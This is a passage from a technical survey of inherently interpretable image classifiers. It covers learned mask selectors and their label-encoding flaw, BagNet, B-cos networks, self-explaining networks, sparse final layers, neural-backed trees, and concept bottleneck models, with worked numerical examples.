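| COCO, DINO | 0.652 | 0.538 | 0.484 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.779 | 0.806 | 0.632 |
| ImageNet, DINO | 0.814 | 0.758 | 0.637 |

With so few images, the 95 per cent intervals for the two mask methods overlap in every row. The evidence on faithfulness is weaker still. For DINO on ImageNet, the correlation is 0.045 in the main results but −0.033 in the appendix, where its interval includes zero. Because of the shape constraint, a single outline can't follow a strongly concave object or one with a hole, and the method captures long thin objects badly.

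### Learned selectors and the encoding problem

An extremal contour takes about 8.6 seconds per image to compute on a graphics card. A trained selector is much faster because it's a second network that produces the mask in one pass.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built an early selector for text. A generator picks words from a beer review, and an encoder predicts the ratings from those words alone. With $z_t = 1$ if the generator picks word $t$, they train both networks to minimise the prediction error plus

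$$\lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first sum keeps the selection short. The second, total variation along a line of text, favours phrases over scattered words. The generator was trained without labels showing which words mattered. For ratings of a beer's appearance, it selected 14 per cent of the words, and 96.3 per cent of those came from sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance.

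Two later methods, L2X and INVASE, apply the same design to images and tables. A selector produces a mask $s$ and a predictor classifies what remains, and training adjusts both to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid s \odot x) - \lambda R(s)\big]$$

where $R(s)$ counts the selected features. (L2X fixes the number in advance instead of penalising it.)

A serious flaw of this joint training is that the selector can encode the label in its choice of pixels. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to select a single pixel from each MNIST digit, and the predictor then classified 96.0 per cent of the digits correctly. The brightness of one pixel can't contain that much information. But the selector receives the whole image, so it can work out the digit and then select, say, pixel 1 for every "0", pixel 2 for every "1" and so on. The predictor only has to learn this code. Jethani and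 colleagues prove that the objective rewards this. If the image determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features never selects more than one.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, make the idea exact. Let $x_v = a$ mean that the features in a subset $v$ have the values $a$, and let $E_v$ record whether the selector chose that subset. The explanation is encoding if, for some of the selections it makes,

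$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

Once we know the values of the selected features, knowing which features the selector chose still gives us information about the label. In the MNIST example, the selected pixel's position would reveal the digit even if the pixel were black every time.

Encoding can also hide a feature that matters. Among patients with chest pain, the result of a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts the risk of death. A selector can choose the right image for each patient and leave out the troponin result, because the choice of image already reveals it.

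The usual remedy prevents the predictor from learning the code. In Jethani and colleagues' REAL-X, the predictor trains on random masks that hide each feature with probability one half, so the positions of the visible pixels give it no clue to the class. The selector then trains against this predictor. A predictor trained this way can also check other selectors, a test they call EVAL-X. L2X's single pixels scored 11.4 per cent on it, close to chance for ten digits. INVASE fell from 93.1 to 50.3 per cent, and REAL-X from 93.8 to 86.7. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, L2X fell from 75 to 54 per cent. Two radiologists ranked the regions selected by four methods on 50 of these X-rays, and REAL-X's average rank was 1.08.

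EVAL-X doesn't catch every encoding explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes deliberately encoded explanations of film reviews that passed the test. One reached an accuracy of 83.7 per cent with selections of ten tokens (words or parts of words). Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score can't be encoding. But explanations have to be short, which can make that score unattainable, and an encoding explanation may then score higher than a non-encoding one. Their own test, STRIPE-X, builds on a direct measure of the extra dependence in their definition.

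Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, object that REAL-X's predictor must handle every possible mask, and the number of masks grows exponentially with the number of features. Their method returns to joint training but replaces part of each feature with a random value of that feature from the data, instead of the zeros used in earlier methods, so the predictor can't easily distinguish replacements from original values. This argument seems weaker for photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Independent random replacements therefore look like static and make the mask easy to see.

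Vandenhirtz and Vogt combine a selector with superpixels. Their loss penalises the selector only when the visible area exceeds a limit, and after training they raise the limit for each image until the classifier is confident enough. On photographs of ten everyday categories from COCO, their classifier used about 40 per cent of each image and was as accurate as one that used the whole image (89.5 and 89.4 per cent). Of the area it selected, 47 per cent lay on the object, compared with 36 per cent for the next best method, COMET, and 25 per cent for random selection. They insist on removing regions completely rather than dimming them, as COMET does. When they inverted COMET's masks, so that the supposedly unimportant regions were bright, the classifier did about as well.

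The selector and classifier still share one loss, so the selector could learn to encode the class in its choice of superpixels, and 100 switches allow far more codes than ten classes need. The selected superpixels overlap with the objects, so the choice is unlikely to be purely a code, but it could be partly one.

### Adding up evidence from small patches

A mask restricts which parts of the image a network receives, but the network can still combine those parts in any way at all. BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, uses the whole image and restricts the combination instead. It is a ResNet-50 in which 1-by-1 filters replace many of the 3-by-3 ones, which keeps the receptive field of each feature down to a small patch. (Saralajew and colleagues use it to audit concept models for this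 reason.) A linear classifier turns the features $h(x_i)$ of each patch into evidence for every class, and the network averages the evidence over all $N$ patches:

$$\ell_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_c^\top h(x_i)$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that a photograph of a gull consists of four patches that don't overlap, and that there are only two classes.

| Patch | Evidence for gull | Evidence for sparrow | Contribution to gull's lead |
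|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Wing | 2 | 3 | −0.25 |
| Water | 4 | −1 | 1.25 |
| Sky | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.50 (total) |

A lead of 1.5 gives "gull" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or 82 per cent. The answer is right, but the water supplies 1.25 of the lead. If we replace the water with a patch that gives no evidence either way, the lead drops to 0.25 and the probability to 56 per cent. We can calculate this from the table without running the network again, because no patch affects the evidence from any other.

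This exactness has let people find real shortcuts. When Brendel and Bethge looked up the patches with the most evidence for "tench", a large fish, many showed fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to photograph a tench while holding it up as a trophy. A sum over patches also does not account for how the parts fit together, so an image of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a complete bicycle. Even so, with 33-pixel patches the right label was among the network's top five for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs. Ordinary networks may be more like this one than one would expect. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs into textures without their overall shapes, the accuracy of VGG-16, an older standard network, fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent.

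*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to chest X-rays. It cuts each 512-by-512 image into an 8-by-8 grid of separate patches, runs the same network on each one and averages the 64 scores for each finding. It converts the average, rather than each score, into a probability, so one patch with very strong evidence can outweigh many others. After training on 223,414 X-rays, the model had an AUC of 0.907 on ten findings, against 0.908 for the same backbone applied to the whole image.

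For each finding, they also checked whether the highest point of the map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined. It did in 48.5 per cent of cases, compared with 37.6 per cent for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network and 81.4 per cent for a radiologist. In one X-ray that the model wrongly labelled as a collapsed lung, the map traced a chest tube. Doctors insert them to treat collapsed lungs, so a model can easily learn to use the tube as a shortcut for the diagnosis.

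Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge the design's limits. Fluid congestion in the lungs often appears as an enlarged heart together with changes in both lungs, and no 64-pixel patch contains all of these signs. A bias that affects the whole image, such as the contrast of one manufacturer's scanner, raises the score of every patch alike, so it leaves no visible spot on the map. The network that processes each patch is still a black box, so the map, like an attribution map, shows where the evidence lies but not what the network responded to there.

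### B-cos networks

Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, also want contributions that add up exactly to the score, but without confining the network to small patches. They change the basic operation of the network. An ordinary unit multiplies its input $x$ by a weight vector $w$ and adds up the results. A B-cos unit first scales the weights to length 1, written $\hat w$, and then computes

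$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat w^\top x \; |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}$$

The additional factor shrinks the output when the input and the weights point in different directions. With $B = 2$, an input of length 1 produces 0.81 if its cosine with the weights is 0.9, and 0.09 if the cosine is 0.3. An ordinary unit with the same weights would produce 0.9 and 0.3. A unit reaches its maximum output only if its weights line up with the input, so training the network to score correct classes highly also pushes its weights to resemble the patterns that identify those classes.

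For a given input, the cosine factor is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. The product of all these matrices is a single matrix, and the entire network reduces to

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x$$

The contribution of input $i$ to class $c$ is $W_{ci}(x)\,x_i$, and these contributions sum to the class score. Ordinary ReLU networks also reduce to a linear map, but people can rarely make sense of it, and it omits the biases, which are constants added at each layer. Böhle and colleagues remove the biases so that the map is complete. They also store each colour value $r$ together with $1 - r$, because a black pixel would otherwise be all zeros and contribute nothing. Integrated gradients have the same problem with the black pixels of a crow.

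To test the maps, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive contribution to each class fell on the right photograph. The maps from a B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90.2 per cent, while integrated gradients scored 57.5 per cent on the same network. The network's accuracy on ImageNet was 75.9 per cent, 0.2 points below the ordinary version. An exact map can still be hard to read. Some of the networks used the edges of the image to raise the scores of all classes at once, then used the object to lower the wrong ones, so the maps highlighted the edges. They largely fixed this by changing the training targets.

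These contributions differ from BagNet's because the matrix $W(x)$ depends on the entire image. For example, a unit with $B = 2$, weights $(1, 0)$ and input $(3, 4)$ has a cosine of 0.6 between its weights and input, so its output is $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$. The map assigns all of this output to the first input and none to the second, yet setting the second input to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. A B-cos map accounts exactly for the score the network produced, but a reader can't use it to work out what the score would be with part of the image removed, as they could with BagNet's map.

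## Applying sparse, additive and tree constraints to learned features

Researchers can use a network to process the pixels and apply the constraints used for tabular data to the network's output, instead of limiting which parts of an image count. If the network reduces a photograph to a dozen numbers, a linear model or a small tree can use those numbers as its columns, and its rules can be as short as rules about a tabular variable such as blood pressure.

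### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola start from linear regression and relax it in two steps. First they let the coefficients depend on the input, so that a neural network computes a new set $\theta(x)$ for every image. By itself this achieves nothing, because such a model is nearly as powerful as any neural network and no easier to interpret. Then they replace the pixels with a small number $k$ of learned features $h_i(x)$:

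$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

Here $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present, and $\theta_i(x)$ measures how much it counts for or against a class. The explanation of a prediction is the list of these $k$ pairs.

A reader can treat $\theta_i(x)$ as a coefficient only if it stays nearly constant when the features change a little. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require that, for every image $x_0$, there is a constant $L$ such that all images $x$ close to it satisfy

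$$\lVert \theta(x) - \theta(x_0) \rVert \le L\, \lVert h(x) - h(x_0) \rVert$$

The coefficients may differ between a 7 and a 2, but not much between two 7s with nearly the same features.

Training enforces this indirectly. If the coefficients really were constant, the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels would be $\theta(x)^\top J_h(x)$, where the matrix $J_h$ holds the gradient of each feature. The regulariser penalises any departure from that:

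$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) \big\rVert$$

By the product rule, the difference inside the bars is $\sum_i h_i(x)\nabla_x\theta_i(x)$, the part of the score's gradient that comes from changes in the coefficients. For example, with a single input, $h(x) = x$ and $\theta(x) = x$, the score is $f(x) = x^2$. At $x = 3$ the coefficient is 3, so a reader would expect raising the feature by 0.1 to add 0.3 to the score. It adds about 0.6, because the coefficient rises too. The true gradient is 6, so the penalty is $|6 - 3| = 3$.

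The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_y + \lambda \mathcal{L}_\theta + \xi \mathcal{L}_h$, where $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the prediction error and $\mathcal{L}_h$ shapes the features. A second network is trained to rebuild the image from $h(x)$ alone, which forces the features to retain information about the image, and a sparsity penalty favors describing each image with few features. The loss does not make the features nameable, so the reader looks at the training images with the highest values of each feature and tries to see what they have in common.

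On MNIST, one feature was high for digits with a diagonal stroke, mostly 7s, and counted strongly towards the predictions for two digits with such a stroke. Another, high for stylised 2s, counted against one of those predictions. The penalty also made explanations more stable. Without it, slightly altered digits received quite different and sometimes contradictory coefficients. Even the strongest penalty reduced accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.7 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the features were mostly dominant colours and simple patterns such as stripes. When the network misclassified a deer as a ship, the explanation showed that the blue background had counted against "deer".

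### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

The stability condition limits how fast $\theta$ changes relative to $h$, but not how fast $h$ changes relative to the image. If a faint change to the image shifts $h$ a lot, the right-hand side of the inequality grows and the condition becomes easier to meet.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 features on MNIST, chose a digit $x$ with label $y$ and a target digit $x_t$ from another class, and searched near $x$ for an altered image $x^*$ that minimises

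$$\lVert h(x^*) - h(x_t) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_y\big(f(x^*), y\big)$$

The first term pulls the features towards those of the target, and the second keeps the original label. In the main example, an altered 9 still looked like a 9 and kept its label, but its features resembled those of a 2. Across the test set, an altered digit's features were typically closer to those of a digit from another class than an unaltered digit's features were to those of its nearest neighbour in its own class.

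The coefficients barely moved, which surprised Zheng and colleagues. This suggests that much of the decision depends on $\theta$, since the features of a 2 combined with the coefficients of a 9 still produced "9". The network that computes $\theta$ receives the whole image, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately gave it most of the model's capacity. It may therefore recognise the digit by itself and output coefficients that produce that label, much as a jointly trained selector can encode the label in its mask.

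Fixing the coefficients doesn't solve the problem either. Zheng and colleagues ran a similar attack on a network that compares each digit with stored examples and uses the same coefficients for every image, so it trivially meets the stability condition. The network matched an altered 2 most closely to a stored 0 but still labeled it "2". The researchers recommend making $h$ itself stable, either by training on altered images like these or by adding a condition on how fast $h$ can change.

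### Sparse final layers

Most image classifiers already end in a linear model with fixed coefficients. The final layer of a ResNet-50 computes each class score as a weighted sum of 2,048 backbone features, so the model is additive in those features but far from sparse. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, leave the backbone alone and refit this layer with the elastic net, a standard regulariser for tables. In its simplest form, for regression, it minimises

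$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\beta^\top z_n + \beta_0 - y_n\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\Big)$$

where $z_n$ holds the backbone features of image $n$, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The last term, the sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes, sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Wong and colleagues fit a whole series of layers, from empty to dense, and keep the sparsest one whose accuracy is within 5 per cent of the best. For ImageNet, about 20 features per class are enough.

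To illustrate pruning, suppose a backbone produces five uncorrelated features, and a positive score means "gull" and a negative one "sparrow". With $\alpha = 1$, refitting moves every coefficient towards zero by $\lambda$ and removes those smaller than $\lambda$ in magnitude. The table shows this for one photograph, with $\lambda = 0.3$.

| Feature | Value | Coefficient before | Contribution before | Coefficient after | Contribution after |
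|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | 1.50 | | 0.80 |

Both versions predict "gull". In the first, feature 4 contributes half of the score despite its small coefficient, because its value in this photograph is so high. Someone who looked only at the two largest coefficients would miss this contribution. The pruned version avoids this problem because it no longer uses feature 4.

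The same thing happens at full scale. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest coefficients for each ImageNet class, accuracy fell from 74.0 to 58.5 per cent with the dense layer, but only from 72.2 to 69.8 per cent with the sparse layer. A short list of features therefore summarizes a sparse layer much better than a dense one.

For each class, a reader sees the remaining coefficients, each shown with an artificial image that maximises its feature and the superpixels that drive that feature in real photographs. For the class "quill", the features seemed to respond to a feathery texture and to a glass bottle in the background. But Wong and colleagues made the artificial images from a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because such images are often hard to interpret when they come from standard vision networks.

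In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) prune further, to an average of five features per class from a pool of only 50. The small pool matters because a network with thousands of features can devote one to a single class, and classifying a bird as a gull because its gull feature is high explains nothing. With 50 features for 200 species, each feature has to serve several species. After fixing the sparse layer, they retrain the backbone to suit it. On ImageNet, pruning cut accuracy from 76.1 to 44.8 per cent and retraining brought it back to 72.8, so the final features must differ considerably from the original ones.

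*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) also removes the coefficients. Each class has a list of exactly five features, and its score is their unweighted sum. An optimiser chooses the 50 features and all the lists together. It favours features that correlate with their classes, penalises features that resemble each other and gives no two classes the same list. The lists for Rottweiler and Doberman share four features, and the fifth responds to the head. The model mistook a Doberman for a Rottweiler in a photograph that didn't show its head, an error that a reader could have predicted from the two lists. *CHiQPM* (2025) is designed to produce more pairs of classes that differ in one feature.

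### Neural-backed decision trees

Tree regularisation gives a small tree the same inputs as the network it imitates. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2021), in *NBDT*, put the tree at the other end, in place of the network's final layer. In a trained network, that layer has one weight vector per class. They

1. group classes with similar weight vectors, step by step, until all the classes form one tree;
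2. give each inner node the average of the weight vectors below it;
3. compare the image's features with the vectors of a node's two children, and convert the two inner products into probabilities;
4. multiply the probabilities along the path to each class and choose the class with the largest product.

They then train the network with an extra loss on these products, since ordinary training separates the classes but not the groups.

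Multiplying the probabilities along each path lets the tree recover from an early mistake. Suppose the first node gives vehicles 0.55 and animals 0.45 for a photograph of a bird. Among vehicles, "plane" and "ship" get 0.5 each, and among animals, "bird" gets 0.9 and "cat" 0.1. An ordinary tree would follow the vehicle branch and never reach "bird". This tree correctly predicts "bird", because its product is 0.405, compared with 0.275 for "plane".

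A reader sees a sequence such as "Animal (90%), Mammal (95%)". The names come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from specific to general, and each node gets the most specific noun that covers all the classes below it. The name describes those classes, but the node's test may depend on something quite different, because it combines all the backbone's features, whereas a tree for a table tests one column at a time. Wan and colleagues point out that birds look more like planes than like cats because birds and planes both appear in the sky, and that WordNet has no noun for the watery setting fish and boats share.

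The animal-or-vehicle node correctly sorted 74.8 per cent of images from 71 classes that were absent from its training, compared with 66.1 per cent for the ordinary network. "Animal or vehicle" is therefore a useful but rough description of what the node tests. About 37 per cent of the tree's errors occurred at the final test between two single classes, where the explanation gives two probabilities but doesn't show what distinguishes, say, a cat from a dog.

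### Combining concept scores with Choquet integrals

Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, begin with features that already have names. CLIP scores how well a photograph matches words such as "muzzle", and they rescale each score to lie between 0 and 1. To combine the scores they use a tool from decision analysis, the 2-additive Choquet integral, which extends a weighted average to pairs of inputs:

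$$C(u) = \sum_j a_j u_j + \sum_{j<l}\big[\,b_{jl}\min(u_j,u_l) + c_{jl}\max(u_j,u_l)\,\big]$$

All the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The minimum works like "and", since it is high only if both scores are, and the maximum works like "or". Suppose "ear" has a weight of 0.4 and the minimum of "ear" and "muzzle" has a weight of 0.6. If "ear" scores 0.9 and "muzzle" scores 0.2, the result is $0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48$, and if both score 0.9, it is 0.9. The SHAP-style contribution of a concept here is exactly its own weight plus half the weight of every pair that includes it, which gives 0.7 for "ear" and 0.3 for "muzzle".

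CHOQOLATE has two layers of these integrals. The first combines the concepts into eight nodes, with a penalty on the pair weights to keep the nodes simple, and the second combines the nodes into class scores. Each node is displayed as a word cloud, with larger words for concepts that contribute more. In a model for photographs of cats, dogs and cars, one cloud contained "ear", "muzzle" and "torso", and another contained "bodywork", "license plate" and "engine", although the training did not specify which concepts belong together.

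Deleting a concept is simple, because setting its weights to zero and rescaling the rest leaves their proportions unchanged. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. Deleting the background concepts after training raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 46.5 to 68.3 per cent, though results varied widely between runs.

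The non-negative weights that make deletion clean also rule out negative evidence, so no explanation can show that a lack of ears made "car" more likely. The number of weights in each node is the square of the number of concepts, which comes to 51,076 for the 226 concepts used on CUB. The concept names can also mislead, since CLIP's score for "tail" is high even for photographs that show only a cat's face.

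### Features that nobody can name

If features have no names, someone has to name them after training. Norrenbrock and colleagues tried this in *Take 5* by measuring how much each feature rose, relative to its full range, in bird photographs with a given CUB attribute. Some features tracked a colour or a needle-shaped bill, but others matched no attribute. They concede that naming every feature is still difficult, even when there are only 50.

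The small pool that prevents features from specialising in one class also makes them harder to name. If each of 1,000 ImageNet classes uses five features from a pool of 50, the average feature serves 100 classes. Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, remark that no person could identify one concept that matters equally to 100 classes. For each feature in trained QPM models, they grouped the training images by activity in the network's earlier layers. They estimate that a feature combines an average of 2.6 distinct concepts on CUB and 4.9 on ImageNet. One feature responded to both white seabirds and sparrows. The exact counts are uncertain, since another version of the grouping that worked about as well gave 4.3 on CUB.

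In the gull example, anyone can check that feature 1 added 1.20 to the pruned score and feature 2 subtracted 0.40. But if nobody can tell whether feature 1 measures white plumage or open water, this two-term sum is no easier to judge than a short decision tree on pixels.

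## Deciding through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models use features that people name before training, so nobody has to guess afterwards what the features stand for. The models first score a photograph for each named concept, such as "striped chest", and then predict the class from those scores alone. Early versions recognised faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea by building the concepts into a modern network.

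Named concepts are attractive because they turn a photograph into a row in a table. CUB's usual 112 attributes each become a column, and a bird expert can judge the coefficient on each. People can also correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur on an X-ray is an artefact, they can change that one score and see whether the diagnosis changes. Such corrections are most useful where concepts are easier to recognise than classes, as with birds, since many people can see the colour of a wing without knowing the species.

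People can use the same operation to answer what-if questions. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak. Changing the bird's size concept from "medium" to "large" may change the prediction from crow to raven. This doesn't work in a network that predicts the class alongside the concepts rather than from them, because changing the concept scores has no effect on the predicted class.

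### Three ways to train the model

The model's concept predictor $g$ turns an image $x$ into $k$ concept scores, and its label predictor $f$ turns those scores into a class, so the prediction is $\hat y = f(g(x))$. To convert an existing network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to $k$ units and add a loss that trains each unit to predict one concept. Training requires a class label $y_i$ and a list of concept labels $c_i$ for each image $x_i$, but the trained model needs only the image to make a prediction.

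With $L_Y$ for the error on the class and $L_C$ for the error on a concept, independent training fits the two parts separately:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ learns from the true concepts but has to work with predicted ones later. It may have seen only zeros and ones in training, and then receive a score of 0.6 for "striped chest". *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) lists this mismatch as the main drawback of independent training. Sequential training avoids it by fitting $g$ first and then training $f$ on the predicted scores:

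$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x_i)), y_i\big)$$

Joint training fits both parts at once:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

A very large $\lambda$ gives roughly the sequential model, and a $\lambda$ near zero gives an ordinary network whose "concepts" can be anything. In between, the class error can reshape the concepts to make them more useful. It can also cause leakage, where the scores carry class information that the concept names don't express.

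On CUB, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24 per cent of the birds, the joint model 19.9 per cent and an ordinary network 17.5 per cent. All three bottlenecks got only 3 to 4 per cent of the concepts wrong. These figures depend on a simplification that Koh and colleagues made because the original attribute labels are noisy. They gave every bird of a species the same labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as having black wings. They also graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical variables, such as the narrowing of the joint space, where all three bottlenecks did at least as well as the ordinary network.

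Training a network with the concepts worked much better than looking for them afterwards. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear models to an ordinary network's internal activity to recover the CUB attributes, the error was 9.3 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent for the network trained with them. On the X-rays, clinical variables were no easier to recover from the features of a self-explaining network than from those of an ordinary one.

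Shared concepts can also protect a model from misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each CUB species onto one type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's error was 62.7 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for the joint bottleneck. A concept such as "black wing" belongs to many species, so it appears against many backgrounds in training and is less tied to any one of them. The protection might not hold with a different list of concepts or a different change in the images.

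### Correcting a missed striped chest

Suppose $f$ is linear and has to choose between two species, with these invented scores and weights:

| Concept | Score | Weight for song sparrow | Weight for chipping sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.1 | 3 | −2 |
| Red-brown cap | 0.4 | −1 | 2 |
| Brown wings | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The song sparrow's total is $0.3 - 0.4 + 0.9 = 0.8$, and the chipping sparrow's is $-0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.5$. The model therefore predicts "chipping sparrow" with a probability of 67 per cent. A person looks at the photograph, sees stripes on the chest and sets the score for stripes to 1. The totals become 3.5 and −0.3, and the model now predicts "song sparrow" with a probability of 98 per cent. This correction is called an intervention, and it requires no retraining.

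In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, $f$ receives unbounded scores, so there is no obvious value for "present". To mark a concept as present, they set its score to the 95th percentile of its scores over the training images, and to mark it as absent, they used the 5th. They suspect this rather arbitrary choice partly explains why those models gained less from corrections than the independent one. When the joint model's $f$ received probabilities instead, corrections helped more, but the model's error without corrections rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

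Most intervention experiments simulate the person's corrections by copying true values from the dataset. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Without corrections, the independent model was slightly worse than the others, but it was the best with all ten concepts corrected because its label predictor had trained on true concepts. A joint model trained with very little weight on the concepts became slightly worse when its concepts were corrected.

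On CUB, each correction sets a group of related attributes, such as every possible wing colour. Koh and colleagues picked the groups at random and changed only concepts visible in the photograph. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, probably because many groups were irrelevant to the bird. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) developed ways to choose which concepts to correct.

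Assuming that corrections are perfect is optimistic. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares perfect corrections with those from an expert and a language model on a synthetic task about robots. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model, for one set of concepts, after each source corrected the concepts whose predictions were uncertain.

| Concepts corrected | Perfect | Expert | Language model |
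|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Up to 1 | 91.8 | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| Up to 3 | 91.8 | 86.6 | 83.5 |
| All uncertain ones | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the first correction. Further corrections from the expert lowered accuracy again, presumably because more answers bring more mistakes. The language model's corrections didn't help here, but on another version of the task they raised accuracy by about three points, from 77.6 per cent.

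### Concept embedding models

How well a bottleneck can perform is limited by its list of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces sorted into 256 classes, with labels for only six yes-or-no concepts. Six yes-or-no answers allow only 64 combinations, so a model restricted to them cannot tell all 256 classes apart, even if it recognises every concept perfectly.

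Adding unlabelled units to the bottleneck lets the network learn information that the named concepts leave out. This restores accuracy, but correcting the named concepts then has little effect, because the label predictor can get most of the information it needs from the unlabelled units.

Concept embedding models instead give each concept more room. For each image and each concept $i$, the network computes two vectors, $\hat c_i^+$ for "present" and $\hat c_i^-$ for "absent". A small scoring function estimates the probability $\hat p_i$ that the concept is present, and the label predictor receives the mixture

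$$\hat c_i = \hat p_i\, \hat c_i^+ + (1 - \hat p_i)\, \hat c_i^-$$

Suppose the vectors for "striped chest" are $\hat c^+ = (2, 1)$ when the stripes are present and $\hat c^- = (-1, 0.5)$ when they are absent, and the model predicts a probability of $\hat p = 0.1$ that they are present. The mixture is $0.1(2, 1) + 0.9(-1, 0.5) = (-0.7, 0.55)$. If a person confirms the stripes, $\hat p$ becomes 1 and the label predictor receives $(2, 1)$. To prepare the model for such corrections, training randomly replaces each predicted probability with the true value a quarter of the time.

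On the faces, the embedding model was about five percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concepts, and it responded strongly to corrections. It also held up under a few wrong corrections, which quickly hurt models that represent each concept with a single number. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the wrong vector carries information about the class.

The drawback of that robustness is that the vector for "striped chest" may also describe the beak, because the two vectors come from the whole image. In one artificial task, the label is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present, which no linear function of two yes-or-no answers can compute. The embedding model solved it with a linear label predictor, so its vectors must have contained more than those two answers. A reader who sees only the probabilities $\hat p_i$ misses this extra information.

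### Getting concepts without labelling images

Koh and colleagues' method needs concept labels for the training images, and few datasets have them. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a trained backbone and take the concepts from elsewhere. For "stripes", they collect 50 images with stripes and 50 without, possibly from another dataset, and fit a linear boundary between the two groups of backbone features. The vector $v_i$ perpendicular to the boundary represents the concept, and a new image with features $z$ gets the score

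$$\frac{z^\top v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}$$

A sparse linear model then predicts the class from these scores. With eight concepts that dermatologists use, it separated malignant from benign skin lesions almost as well as the original network (AUC 0.947 versus 0.963). On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, 170 general concepts were too few, and accuracy fell from 70.1 to 52.0 per cent.

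If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, the example images are unnecessary, because CLIP places images and text in the same space and its vector for the word "stripes" can serve as $v_i$. With more concepts obtained this way, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 60.0 per cent. Yuksekgonul and colleagues can recover most of the remaining loss in accuracy with a second predictor that uses the backbone features directly. They fit it last and keep the concept weights fixed. But a person who corrects a concept can no longer be sure that the model has stopped relying on it, because the second predictor may use the same information.

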